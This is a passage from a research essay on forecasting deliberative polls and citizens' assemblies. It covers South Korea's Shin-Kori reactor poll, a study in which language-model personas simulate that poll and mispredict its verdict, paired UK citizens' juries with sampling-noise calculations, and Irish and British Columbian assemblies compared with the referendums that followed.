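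A government-appointed committee of nine ran the poll. In late August and early September, interviewers telephoned 20,006 adults and asked their opinion of the reactors and whether they would take part in further discussion. The number who agreed was 5,981 according to Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation, but 5,047 according to *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021). The committee drew 500 of these volunteers by lottery, balancing them by sex, age and existing opinion about the reactors.

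Fishkin had argued in *Why deliberative polling?*, in the Korea JoongAng Daily, that the 500 should resemble the 20,000 in their attitudes as well as their demographics. Matching attitudes also makes a verdict easier to forecast, because neither side can start with extra supporters through chance in the selection.

The committee mailed each participant a 70-page book with chapters written by each of the two camps, and reversed the order of those chapters in half the copies. Experts checked the book's numbers, but nobody reviewed its other arguments. There were also eleven video lectures. From 13 to 15 October, the 471 people who stayed to the end met in Cheonan for four sessions. Each session had presentations by both camps, an hour of discussion in groups of nine or ten, and questions to the camps. Participedia reports that many found the hour too short, especially because each group spent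 a good part of it writing the single question it could put to each camp.

On 20 October the committee announced that 59.5 per cent wanted to resume construction and 40.5 per cent wanted to stop it (Associated Press, *South Koreans recommend gov't complete 2 nuclear reactors*, 2017). Moon accepted the verdict two days later and construction resumed.

The same people also answered a question about the country's energy policy: 53.2 per cent wanted South Korea to use less nuclear power, 35.5 per cent wanted no change and 9.7 per cent wanted more. Moon therefore kept his phase-out and ruled out any new reactors. Japanese media reported that the public had rejected the phase-out, but Isozaki (2018) argues in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* that participants cared most about safety and wanted less nuclear power, and probably voted to finish the two reactors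 because nothing could replace them quickly. A forecaster asked only whether the panel would "support nuclear power" could have been right or wrong depending on which of the two answers counted.

An earlier panel on nuclear power would have been a poor guide to the Korean result. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean poll with one that the Japanese government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster, in which support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. The Korean panel had different options, one of which meant abandoning reactors that the country had already begun to pay for.

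### The undecided third

More than a third of the panel (35.8 per cent) had not made up their minds at the first survey. After the three days in Cheonan, only 3.3 per cent were still undecided. Among those who chose a side, the share for resuming construction was 57.0 per cent at first, 59.3 per cent after the book and lectures, and 59.2 per cent at the end. (The announced 59.5 and 40.5 per cent add up to 100, so they presumably come from a version of the question that left out "undecided".)

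These figures make the panel look much more settled than it was. Among all participants, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting rose from about 28 to 39 per cent. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, give rough counts of 130 undecided people before the three-day session and 13 after it. Over a hundred people made up their minds in those three days, and the balance between the two sides hardly changed. Unless switches in both directions cancelled out, the newly decided must have split in about the same proportion as those who had already decided.

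The no-change forecast needs a rule for undecided participants. Leaving them undecided gives a forecast of 37 per cent for resuming, which is not a majority of the panel. Assuming that they will divide like the rest gives 57.0 per cent, which picks the winning side and is only 2.2 points below the final 59.2 per cent. Pollsters routinely make this assumption, but it is still a guess about what deliberation will do, and in a closer contest it could easily determine which side is forecast to win.

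The no-change forecast missed by 2.2 points. VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* gives the poll's margin of error as 3.6 points, so a second panel of the same kind could well have differed from the first by more than the forecast did. But Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* (2023) reports that a later Korean panel's support for small electoral districts rose from 43 to 56 per cent. A no-change forecast for that panel would have missed by 13 points and put the wrong side ahead.

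### The panel rebuilt from language models

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at KAIST, a South Korean university of science and technology, describe the simulation in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They took 498 real records from the first telephone survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age. For each record, they prompted a language model to answer as a citizen with that person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, without telling it what the person thought about the reactors.

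Each of these agents first chose between resuming and halting. It then received a summary of each camp's case, about 340 Korean characters long, and chose again. The researchers then put the agents into 83 groups of six for three rounds of discussion. In each round, every agent read the discussion so far and added two to four sentences, and after each round it gave a private answer. As a control, the same agents also wrote three contributions in a sealed monologue, where each agent saw only its own earlier ones.

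The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side. The last column is the difference between the percentage after the debate and the real result of 59.2 per cent.

| | First survey | After information | After debate | After monologue | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| No-change forecast | 57.0 | 57.0 | 57.0 | – | −2.2 |
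| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | −10.1 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | −14.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | −15.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | −16.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | −22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | −28.6 |

All six models forecast a final majority for halting the reactors. Their average error was 17.7 points, eight times that of the no-change forecast, and even the best model's error was more than four times that of the no-change forecast. Because the models agreed on the outcome, someone who checked them against one another would have advised Moon that the panel was going to cancel the project.

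Much of this error was present before any discussion. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5 started close enough to the panel's 57 per cent for chance to explain the difference. Where two groups of real respondents, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points, the agents put them in the right order in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. But the agents' level of support within a group was off by 10 to 32 points on average.

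A forecaster who had the real first survey could discard the simulated starting point and keep only the simulated change. Starting each model from the panel's 57.0 per cent and adding the agents' movement gives these predictions:

| | Simulated change | Prediction from the real start | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | +1.9 | 58.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +5.9 | 62.9 | +3.7 |
| GPT-6-sol | −2.8 | 54.2 | −5.0 |
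| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | −14.5 | 42.5 | −16.7 |
| GPT-6-luna | −24.5 | 32.5 | −26.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | −46.0 | 11.0 | −48.2 |

Three of the models now predict the correct side, and DeepSeek is more accurate than the no-change forecast. But nobody could have known in advance to pick DeepSeek, which originally had the second-worst starting point of the six, after Qwen, and the worst final figure. The average error is 16.8 points, hardly better than before. Starting from a good opinion poll therefore does not fix these simulations, because the direction and size of the change they predict are also unreliable.

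The summaries explain part of the error. The real panel's support for resuming rose by 2.3 points after it studied its book and lectures, but reading the summaries lowered the agents' support in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points for Qwen. The researchers wrote the summaries themselves, and the case for halting may have been stronger in them than in the 70-page book.

### Whether the agents responded to one another

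The sealed monologue, in which each agent writes to itself three times instead of debating in a group, tests whether the debate itself affected the result. In the Shin-Kori simulation, the monologue's final shares were within nine points of the debate's for every model. On average, they were slightly closer to the real verdict than the debate's, with an error of 15.3 points.

Jang and colleagues found the same thing on a set of other Korean policy questions, where they started each group of six agents with three on either side. In five of the six models, the average number of agents on each side after the debate was within half an agent of the number after a sealed monologue. The debate transcripts look like persuasion because between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents of GPT-6-sol, the model they studied most closely, changed sides, and most groups reached a clear majority. Agents did have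 some influence on each other in individual groups, mostly on the one question that had already divided GPT-6-sol's personas.

Agents changed position much less often when a single line in the first round stated which side they were on. The share that moved fell from about half to nearly zero for GPT-6-sol and dropped sharply for the other models. In the reactor simulation, the researchers told each agent how its real respondent had answered the first survey. Final errors shrank to between 5 and 16 points, and five of the six models had a majority for resuming construction. But the agents were mostly repeating what they had been told. Among those whose answer after the summaries conflicted with the reminder, at least 88 per cent ended on the side named in the reminder. Such a simulation is an indirect and less accurate version of the no-change forecast.

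In another test, each agent received an argument against its current position, with or without a label naming its source. When the label presented the argument as the agent's own last contribution, 93 per cent of GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides. The share was 75 per cent with no label, 34 per cent when the argument was attributed to an expert, and 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant. Every model's agents gave less weight to an argument from a fellow participant than to the same argument without a source. The test had no human comparison group. Real people may also discount what a stranger at their table says, but they are unlikely to abandon a view because someone shows them an opposing argument and falsely tells them they made it.

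An official who read the agents' transcripts would learn almost nothing about how accurate the predicted verdict was. Jang and colleagues had two other models grade the transcripts for justification, respect, concern for the common good and responsiveness to earlier points. Groups in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as groups in which many did, except on concern for the common good.

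### How far the failure reaches

The models had less information and less chance to deliberate than the citizens did. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in all six models, several of which are their makers' smaller and cheaper ones. They used the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 only to grade transcripts. The models deliberated in three rounds of a few sentences, while the citizens had a month of study and three days with experts and moderators. The five attributes also leave out most of what shapes a person's view of nuclear power, such as whether they live near a reactor or trust the company that runs it.

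It is also a single poll with a yes-or-no question, and opinion among decided participants barely moved, so it is a weak test of whether a model can predict change. The committee released individual answers only from the first survey, so nobody can check whether the agents that switched sides resembled the people who did.

The finding about starting opinions rests on more than one poll. Jang and colleagues also gave eight policy questions to 640 Korean personas and compared the answers with national surveys of 2,800 and 3,008 people. Each model's answers differed from the surveys by an average of between 23 and 31 points. Answering "50 per cent" to all eight questions would have given an average error of 9 points. All of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred promoting flexible work for parents to raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with 61 per cent of real respondents.

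The gap could arise partly because each persona gives the most likely answer for someone of its type. If every type leans 60 to 40 the same way, the simulated population is then unanimous. But letting the model vary its answers at random did not narrow the gap. Giving personas fuller biographies, rather than just age, sex, education and region, did not narrow it either.

A stronger model with richer information still differed from the human results by 12.4 percentage points on average in Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published in 2026. Pew used Claude Opus 4.6, with extended profiles and a low level of reasoning, to create "digital twins", simulated versions of the members of its American survey panel. The twins repeated three real surveys from January, March and April 2026, on subjects from the Trump administration to sleep habits. The average error was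 16.1 points for Republicans and people who leaned Republican, and 15.1 for Black adults.

The twins were too much alike. Ninety-seven per cent of the Hispanic twins answered that they were likely to follow the football World Cup, against 42 per cent of real Hispanic adults. Among Democrats, 86 per cent of the twins answered that it is bad for the country that some people have fortunes of a billion dollars, against 45 per cent of real Democrats. The twelve-point error is much smaller than the errors in the Korean surveys, but the two studies used different questions with different numbers of possible answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the better model and profiles helped.

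A 12-point error in estimating starting opinion could put the Shin-Kori panel's initial 57 per cent at 45. A forecaster of panels can avoid this error with a telephone survey, which measures starting opinion directly and costs far less than a deliberative poll. The error matters most if a predictor has to cover thousands of questions with no polling.

All this evidence is about persona simulation. The failure of 498 simulated personas does not show that a model asked directly for a probability would have done badly. A direct forecast could have taken into account how undecided people had split at earlier panels and that the project was already under way.

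### The case for simulated deliberation

Supporters of simulated deliberation mostly want it for purposes other than forecasting. When a decision about a new virus cannot wait for a panel, a health official could have a model write a debate about travel bans and quarantine within minutes, and send a summary to real communities for comment within three days. Trainee moderators could practise on simulated groups. Researchers could try changes to a panel's design that would be too expensive to test on people, and a teacher whose students have similar backgrounds could introduce a view that none of them holds. Most supporters see these uses as a complement to human deliberation, with people still making the judgment.

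Some of these uses require very little of the simulation. A trainee moderator needs a group that interrupts and misunderstands, but its final vote doesn't have to match the country's. The health official needs the main objections to come up. Jang and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging for the health official, since the number of distinct reasons each agent gave nearly doubled over the debate, and most agents gave reasons on both sides. But their benchmarks measured opinions, so they could not check whether real people would give these reasons, or whether an important one was missing.

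Using such agents to test panel designs looks less promising. On most of the policy questions, GPT-6-sol's groups reached much the same position whether all six agents had started on one side, all on the other, or three on each. A researcher using such agents to study how a group's make-up affects its verdict might conclude that make-up hardly matters, when the agents had simply responded little to the group.

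Supporters also suggest that towns and universities that can't afford an advisory citizens' assembly could use a simulation instead. This use does depend on the simulation getting the final opinion right, and the Shin-Kori results count heavily against it. A town council that commissioned such a simulation would receive a well-argued report with a majority on the wrong side. Supporters themselves propose checking simulations by comparing their opinion shifts with those of real deliberating groups, and all six models did badly on that comparison.

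### Outcomes the models already knew

When Jang and colleagues asked each model directly, without a persona, which way the 2017 panel had gone, all six answered correctly. The poll was nine years old and much had been written about it. Yet when the same models answered as citizens, they produced a majority for halting construction.

Knowing the outcome may still have helped the models. Jang and colleagues repeated the simulation with a fictional plant called Garam, changed most of the place names and removed the date. No model came more than two points closer to the real verdict, and three moved much further away. GPT-6-luna's final share for resuming construction fell from 45.0 to 18.7 per cent, and the average error across the six models rose from 17.7 to 25.6 points. The researchers reasonably conclude that knowing the outcome does not explain the mismatch. But the real names may have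 made the simulations look better than they were, though the names could also have brought in other facts about the plant, such as its safety record. The disguise was also incomplete, because the summaries still mentioned the Gyeongju earthquake and that construction was 28.8 per cent complete.

The problem is much worse for a direct forecast, because a model asked today for the probability that the 2017 panel would vote to resume construction can recall the result and answer 0.99. Its Brier score of 0.0001 would show only that the result was in its training data. The same problem affects tests based on America in One Room and every other well-documented panel, and instructing a model to ignore the result does not guarantee that it will. A model whose training data ended before the panel met would avoid the problem, but for a 2017 poll it would be far weaker than any model someone would want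 to use now.

The remaining option is to forecast panels that have not yet met, which is the approach used in the audit described later. Jang and colleagues, like Wali and Tayyab, instead simulated panels whose results had been public for years, and Hewitt and colleagues compared their chatbot conversations with finished polls.

In September 2017, someone who had seen the first survey could easily have forecast that 57 per cent would favour resuming construction, with a standard deviation of six points to allow for the undecided and the unknown effect of the discussions. That implies a probability of about 0.88 that a majority would vote to resume. A majority did, so the forecast would have earned a Brier score of about 0.015. A forecaster who had recklessly claimed to be certain of that result would have scored a perfect zero, so one verdict, even one obtained from 471 people over a month,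 is not enough to distinguish a careful forecaster from a lucky one.

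## Repeated and parallel juries

Nobody convened a second panel on the Shin-Kori reactors, so it is unknown whether another 471 South Koreans would also have voted to finish building them. Organisers seldom pay to hold the same deliberation twice. The few who have mostly used small juries, and their results give a rough idea of how much a verdict depends on the particular jury.

### One jury, two hearings

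One way to test a jury's consistency is to reconvene it on a similar case, but jurors who recognise one another may repeat their old verdict merely because they remember it. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, avoided this by changing participants' online pseudonyms, so that the same people met again without realising it. According to JD Supra, a legal publishing site, 1,403 people took part in 259 trials, deliberating by text chat, and juries decided the similar case the same way about 63 per cent of the time.

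Hu and colleagues found that the juries were as consistent as individuals. They had expected less consistency because earlier research suggested that one early remark can set off a cascade, so the same people might reach opposite verdicts depending on who spoke first. When the researchers added up the votes of people who had not deliberated together, the combined verdicts matched only about 46 per cent of the time.

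Juries were consistent partly because discussion strengthened whatever opinion the majority held at the start. Research on mock trials, much of it from the 1970s, supports this. *Evolutionary game model of group choice dilemmas on hypergraphs* (2021), which draws on those trials, quotes the finding that a jury "tends to decide in the end whichever way the initial majority lies". If the same people return, they probably start with the same majority opinion, and discussion strengthens it again. A different jury might start with a different majority opinion and strengthen that one just as reliably. Because the experiment retests the same jury, it doesn't show whether different juries would decide a question the same way, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

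The percentages are also hard to interpret. Two independent verdicts on the same yes-or-no question match at least half the time in the long run, since even two coin flips match that often. Unless it arose by chance, the 46 per cent figure suggests that jurors saw real differences between the "similar" cases or that more than two verdicts were possible. The 63 per cent figure is probably affected too, so it may understate how often a jury would repeat its verdict on an identical case.

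### Two juries, one question

British researchers have several times given different juries the same question, programme and witnesses. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two three-day juries in Greater Manchester, each with 17 members. The jurors considered whether a National Health Service body should be allowed to link people's hospital and family doctor records, with names removed, for purposes such as research. The first jury voted unanimously to allow it, and the second voted 13 to 4 in favour.

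The jurors also decided who should have access to the records. These are the numbers in favour, out of 17, before and after each jury.

| Who would use the records | Jury 1 | Jury 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 10 → 15 | 7 → 17 |
| NHS staff studying how doctors prescribe | 15 → 15 | 14 → 17 |
| University staff studying how doctors prescribe | 9 → 15 | 14 → 14 |
| Local authorities planning care homes | 4 → 10 | 6 → 6 |
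| A company comparing hospitals' deaths after surgery | 5 → 10 | 1 → 6 |
| An insurer setting premiums | 2 → 3 | 0 → 1 |
| A drug company considering research on a genetic disease | 7 → 12 | 5 → 10 |

The two majorities agreed on five of the seven questions. On the other two, about local authorities and the company comparing hospitals, one jury was in favour by 10 to 7 and the other against by 11 to 6. An official who had convened only one jury could not have known that the other would disagree. Starting opinion does not explain the split over local authorities, because the jury that ended up in favour had begun with fewer supporters. But the gap is only four votes, and randomly dividing the 34 final answers into two groups of 17 would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

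Tully, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Commercial use of health data*, repeated the exercise with juries of 18 in Manchester and York, a week apart. The jurors considered eight uses of anonymised patient data, and the two juries came out on the same side on seven. Support for letting a software company use records to help diagnose sepsis rose from 8 to 15 in Manchester and from 5 to 15 in York. The exception was a plan to help family doctors identify frail elderly patients who needed extra care. York's support went from 14 to 13, but Manchester's fell from 16 to 9, with 6 against and 3 unsure. Jurors had begun to argue about whether the NHS could afford to deliver the care and whether patients would find it intrusive. The juries differ on this plan only if the unsure jurors are counted, because 9 is not a majority of all 18 Manchester jurors but is a majority of the 15 who took a side.

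Across the two studies, the majorities of the paired juries agreed on 12 of 15 questions. A forecast that each jury would not change from its own opening survey picked the right side in 21 of 30 cases. The other jury's verdict would have picked the right side in 24, including six of the nine that the no-change forecast got wrong. On several questions, deliberation moved both juries in the same direction, which gives a forecaster a pattern to learn that an opinion poll would not show.

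A third pair of juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions if that makes them less accurate. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran five-day juries of 18 people in Manchester and Coventry. Jurors chose between a system that explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one that matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one that beat the expert and gave none. The juries voted similarly on diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys and a criminal justice case. On recruitment, Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the one with a partial explanation. If the 36 votes were divided at random between the two juries, a gap this large would appear less than one time in fifty. This is not conclusive, because any of the four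 scenarios could have produced a gap by chance, but it is the best evidence in these studies that two juries differed by more than chance.

The German sociologist Peter Dienel devised planning cells in the 1970s. Each cell has about 25 randomly chosen people, who work through a fixed programme over several days in groups of five whose membership changes. Several cells usually consider the same question in parallel, and the organisers combine their conclusions in a single citizens' report. Each cell's votes would be ideal data for a forecaster if organisers routinely published them, because disagreements between cells show how repeatable a verdict is, and the combined report can hide those disagreements.

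### Boulder and Colorado Springs

The Dallas results could reflect a group effect or the effect of good arguments on one side. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, compared liberal groups from Boulder with conservative groups from Colorado Springs. The 63 Colorado citizens met in ten groups, most of six people, and discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and a treaty on global warming.

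Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group became more uniform, and the two cities ended further apart than they began. A shift towards the better argument would not easily produce this result unless liberals and conservatives brought different arguments or weighed the same ones differently, which is close to what Sunstein's law predicts.

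These groups were like-minded by design, unlike the mixed tables of a deliberative poll, so they don't show that such polls are unstable. They do show why a forecasting question should specify the population. Someone who knew which city a group came from could have predicted which way its views would move, while someone told only that it was "a group of Coloradans" would have had to give odds near even.

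### Sources of disagreement between panels

Chance in who is selected is the most obvious source of differences between juries. The British organisers reduced it by choosing jurors to match national surveys of attitudes to privacy or automation, as the Korean committee had done with attitudes to the reactors. But most jurors in the 2018 juries and the AI juries had answered advertisements on a job website. If people who answer such advertisements differ from the rest of the public, both juries in a pair share the same bias, so agreement between them doesn't rule it out.

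Deliberately changing the members can also change the result. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) modelled every person who had labelled a dataset, so that a user could choose a jury of simulated labellers to decide, for example, whether a comment was toxic. The juries practitioners chose changed 14 per cent of classifications. The simulated jurors did not talk to each other, so membership alone caused these changes.

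Real jurors' opinions don't all move by the same amount when they deliberate. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two online deliberative polls covering 32 countries, with 6,342 and 1,529 people. They ranked people by their opinions before and after. On 97 per cent of questions in the larger poll and 93 per cent in the smaller, the two rankings agreed less among people who had deliberated than among those who had only answered the surveys. So people change their order as well as moving together. In the second Manchester jury of 2018, support for giving local authorities access stayed at six because three jurors moved in each direction. With only 17 people, such moves will not always cancel out.

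Forecasters can allow for some effects of discussion because they are systematic. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members and found that juries awarded more money than their median member had favoured beforehand. They attribute this to an advantage in debate for people arguing for higher awards. A forecast that the jury will award its median member's initial figure would therefore usually be too low, and repeating the trial with new jurors would not remove the upward shift.

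The British pairs cannot show how much facilitators and experts matter, because both juries in each pair had the same ones. The experts' performance was still not quite the same each time. Several jurors, particularly in York, thought the questioning of witnesses seemed "rehearsed", because the witnesses had gone through it in Manchester a week earlier. Whether people meet online or in person may matter less. Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes 36 workshops on AI in public services in 2025, half online and half in person, with 280 people assigned at random. Attitudes rose by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the formats. The averages for the 18 workshops of each kind could be similar even if individual workshops differed widely, and those differences matter more to someone forecasting a single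 panel.

Wording can change the answer even when the people stay the same. Four members of the second jury of 2018 voted against creating the linked records, but a day later none of the 17 members chose "no" in the final questionnaire, which also offered several forms of "yes" and a space for other answers. In the first jury, eight members voted that the NHS need only publish its plans, without giving patients a choice, but only two chose that option in the questionnaire. Some of them had changed their minds in between, so the format was not the only cause. Juries are even harder to compare when they write their own conclusions. Connected by Data's *Foundations of Fairness* describes three juries on NHS data, in Taunton, Leeds and London, that each wrote their own recommendations. Researchers then had to combine these into a summary, and any count of agreements would depend on how they did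 it.

The juries in each pair met too close together in time to test the effect of the date. Opinions faded after Dallas, which suggests that a year's gap could matter more than a new set of jurors.

### How far two samples differ by chance

The contribution of random sampling is the easiest to calculate. Let p be the share of the whole population that would vote yes after going through the protocol, and suppose that each panel is a simple random sample of n people who vote independently. The difference between two panels' shares will then stay, 95 per cent of the time, within about

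1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

If p is 60 per cent, this is about 6 percentage points for panels of 500 and 14 for panels of 100. Two panels of 100 could therefore report 53 and 67 per cent even if their organisers ran them the same way. If p is 55 per cent, a panel of 100 will have no majority in favour about 18 per cent of the time, including ties.

The differences between the paired juries are consistent with a large role for sampling. On the seven access questions of 2018, the number in favour differed by an average of 2.4 jurors, compared with about 1.7 if the same votes had been divided between the juries at random. On the eight questions of 2019, the average difference was 1.5, the same as random division would give. The juries may still have had some influence of their own. Fifteen related questions cannot rule this out, and balancing the juries by attitude should have made them more alike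 than random division would.

If discussion at tables of m people produces a correlation of ρ between votes at the same table, the variance of the panel's result grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With tables of ten and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.45. A panel of 500 then has the precision of about 345 independent people, and the 6-point range widens to 7 points.

Influences on the whole panel are worse, because adding members does not reduce them. Suppose, for illustration, that the mix of moderator, witnesses and that week's news shifts each panel's result up or down with a standard deviation of five points. Two panels of 500 could then differ by 15 points, and two panels of 5,000 could still differ by 14. Nobody has measured the actual standard deviation for deliberative polls, because that would require convening many panels under one protocol.

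### The noise ceiling

All this variation lowers the noise ceiling. The table gives the chance that a panel will have a majority in favour if sampling is the only source of variation. The figure in brackets is the average Brier score of a forecaster who knows that chance exactly.

| Support in the population | 17 members | 100 members | 500 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% (0.22) | 82% (0.15) | 99% (0.01) |
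| 60% | 80% (0.16) | 97% (0.03) | over 99.9% (0.00) |
| 70% | 96% (0.04) | over 99.9% (0.00) | over 99.9% (0.00) |

When support is 55 per cent, a panel of 500 is a much fairer test of a forecaster than a jury of 17, as long as influences that affect the whole panel at once are small.

Parallel panels also make it possible to estimate the ceiling without knowing public opinion. If the chance of a yes is q, two independent panels under the same protocol agree with probability

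A = q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q).

The best possible Brier score, q(1 − q), is therefore half the rate at which paired panels disagree. This also holds on average across questions with different values of q. The health-data juries disagreed on 3 of 15 questions, which gives a best possible score of about 0.10. That estimate is rough, and it leaves out the variation that different witnesses and facilitators would add, because each pair had the same ones. Even so, an auditor should not expect scores near zero for forecasts of juries this size.

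Forecasters should give a probability distribution over the share of yes votes, wide enough to include sampling variation and whatever the protocol leaves open. Predicting only that "the panel will vote yes" omits most of what matters. For a panel of 500 drawn from a population with 55 per cent support, the probability of a majority is 0.99 if sampling is the only source of variation. Adding the five-point variation between panels lowers it to 0.82, although the central forecast is still 55 per cent. An auditor can score the distribution by asking for the probabilities that support will exceed 40, 50 and 60 per cent and averaging the three Brier scores.

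## Ireland's abortion assembly and the authority of a forecast verdict

A panel's verdict can be stable and easy to forecast without giving anyone a reason to act on it. Ireland is the best-known case of a country acting on such a verdict. Its citizens' assembly voted in 2017 to end the constitutional ban on abortion, and the electorate voted the same way a year later. Other assemblies' proposals have done worse with voters, which raises the question of what gives a panel's verdict authority and how much of that authority a forecast of the verdict could have.

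### Five weekends and a referendum

Irish voters put the abortion ban into their constitution in 1983. The resulting Article 40.3.3 committed the state to defend "the right to life of the unborn" with due regard to "the equal right to life of the mother" (quoted in Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). Doctors could end a pregnancy only when the woman's life was at serious risk. In July 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, to consider this article and four other topics.

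Red C, a polling company, recruited members to match the census by age, sex, social class and region. Laffoy later described the members' work to a committee of Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2017). They met for five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. Laffoy had planned four, but added a fifth so that members would not have to rush the wording of the ballots. They heard 25 experts, 17 advocacy and other groups, and the personal stories of six women whose pregnancies the article had affected. The public sent more than 13,000 submissions.

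Members voted in a series of secret ballots. *Ballot 1* was on whether to retain the article in full, and a majority for retaining it would have ended the process. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) recorded the following results.

| Proposal | For | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the article in full | 12 | 79 | 13% |
| Replace or amend the article, rather than simply delete it | 50 | 39 | 56% |
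| Have the new clause authorise parliament to legislate on abortion | 51 | 38 | 57% |
| Make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons | – | – | 64% |

Most of the 39 on the losing side of the second vote probably wanted to delete the article, so the narrow margin doesn't mean the assembly was divided over keeping the ban. Members accepted the draft wording of the first two ballots but revised the other two during the weekend. A forecaster working a month earlier would have had to guess how those two would be worded as well as how members would vote.

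Among members who supported abortion without restriction, 48 per cent wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44 per cent wanted 22 weeks and 8 per cent wanted no limit. Of everyone who voted, 36 per cent opposed abortion without restriction, 31 per cent supported it up to 12 weeks and 33 per cent supported it up to 22 weeks or with no limit. The median member therefore favoured 12 weeks, the limit the government later proposed.

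On 25 May 2018, on a turnout of 64.1 per cent, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to replace the article with a clause allowing parliament to legislate on abortion. The assembly's nearest equivalent was its first ballot, in which 87 per cent voted against keeping the article in full. That is 20 points above the referendum result, and with 91 members voting, sampling error would rarely exceed seven points. The assembly's later figure of 64 per cent is within three points of the referendum result, but this doesn't show that its 99 members predicted the country's vote, because they were voting on what the law should allow and the referendum was about whether parliament could make such a law at all.

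The comparison is even harder to interpret because the government had published its 12-week plan before the referendum, so many people were in effect voting on the plan as well. The assembly and the electorate clearly took the same side, but it is impossible to tell how closely they agreed from two different questions asked a year apart.

### Assemblies that the voters did not follow

In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 citizens how the province should elect its legislature. *Making Every Vote Count* (British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, 2004) describes their eleven months of work, including six weekends of lessons on voting systems and 50 public hearings. The members voted 123 to 31 for the single transferable vote over a mixed system. Under the single transferable vote, people rank candidates in districts with several seats. The members then voted 146 to 7 to recommend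 it to the province.

In the referendum of May 2005, 57.69 per cent of voters agreed with them, including a majority in 77 of the 79 electoral districts. The proposal still failed because the legislature had required 60 per cent of the whole vote as well as a majority in at least 48 districts (Elections BC, *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform*, 2005). When the province voted on the same system again in 2009, support fell to 39.1 per cent, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia.

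The assembly's 95 per cent support therefore compares with 58 per cent of voters in one year and 39 per cent four years later. Members had learned far more about voting systems than most voters had, and may have been right. But only 1,715 people replied to the staff's 23,034 letters to say they were interested, and people willing to spend most of a year on electoral systems may well dislike the existing one. Members also heard mostly from people who wanted change, both in the hearings and in the written submissions.

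Ireland's referendums of March 2024 look at first like a plain rejection of the recommendations of a citizens' assembly. In 2021, an assembly on gender equality had recommended extending the constitution's protection of the family beyond families based on marriage. It also recommended replacing an article about women's "duties in the home" with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community.

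The government put its own wording to the voters. According to IrishCentral, the family amendment would have recognised families based on "other durable relationships", a phrase the assembly had not used. The care amendment committed the state only to "strive" to support care by family members for one another, whereas the assembly had proposed obliging it to take reasonable measures to support care, including care in the wider community.

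The family amendment was rejected by 67.7 per cent of voters and the care amendment by 73.9 per cent. The second figure is the largest No vote on RTÉ's (2024) list of defeated Irish referendums. Turnout was only 44.4 per cent (International IDEA, 2024).

The wording seems to have mattered a great deal. The Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) notes that nobody had proposed a legal definition of a durable relationship, or explained what the change would mean for tax, inheritance or immigration. In a survey that the commission cites, 38 per cent of No voters on the family amendment gave the vagueness of that phrase as their main reason. Such figures may not represent all No voters. Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024), based on interviews with 3,557 people leaving polling stations, found 57 per cent voting No on the family amendment,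 11 points below the real result. No voters had probably refused interviews more often than Yes voters, and those who refused may have had other reasons for voting No.

The electorate never voted on the assembly's own proposals, so it is unknown whether they would have passed. Some No voters wanted no change at all and would presumably have rejected them too. Either way, a correct forecast that the assembly would support a duty to back care would not have been evidence about a promise to strive to do so.

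### Authority as procedure and authority as evidence

A verdict has authority for someone if it gives them a reason to go along with it even if they would have decided differently. A panel's verdict can get part of its authority from the panel's procedure, if people took part on fair terms, others can question what they did, and somebody is accountable for the result. It can also have authority as evidence of what the public would think after deliberating, or of what is right.

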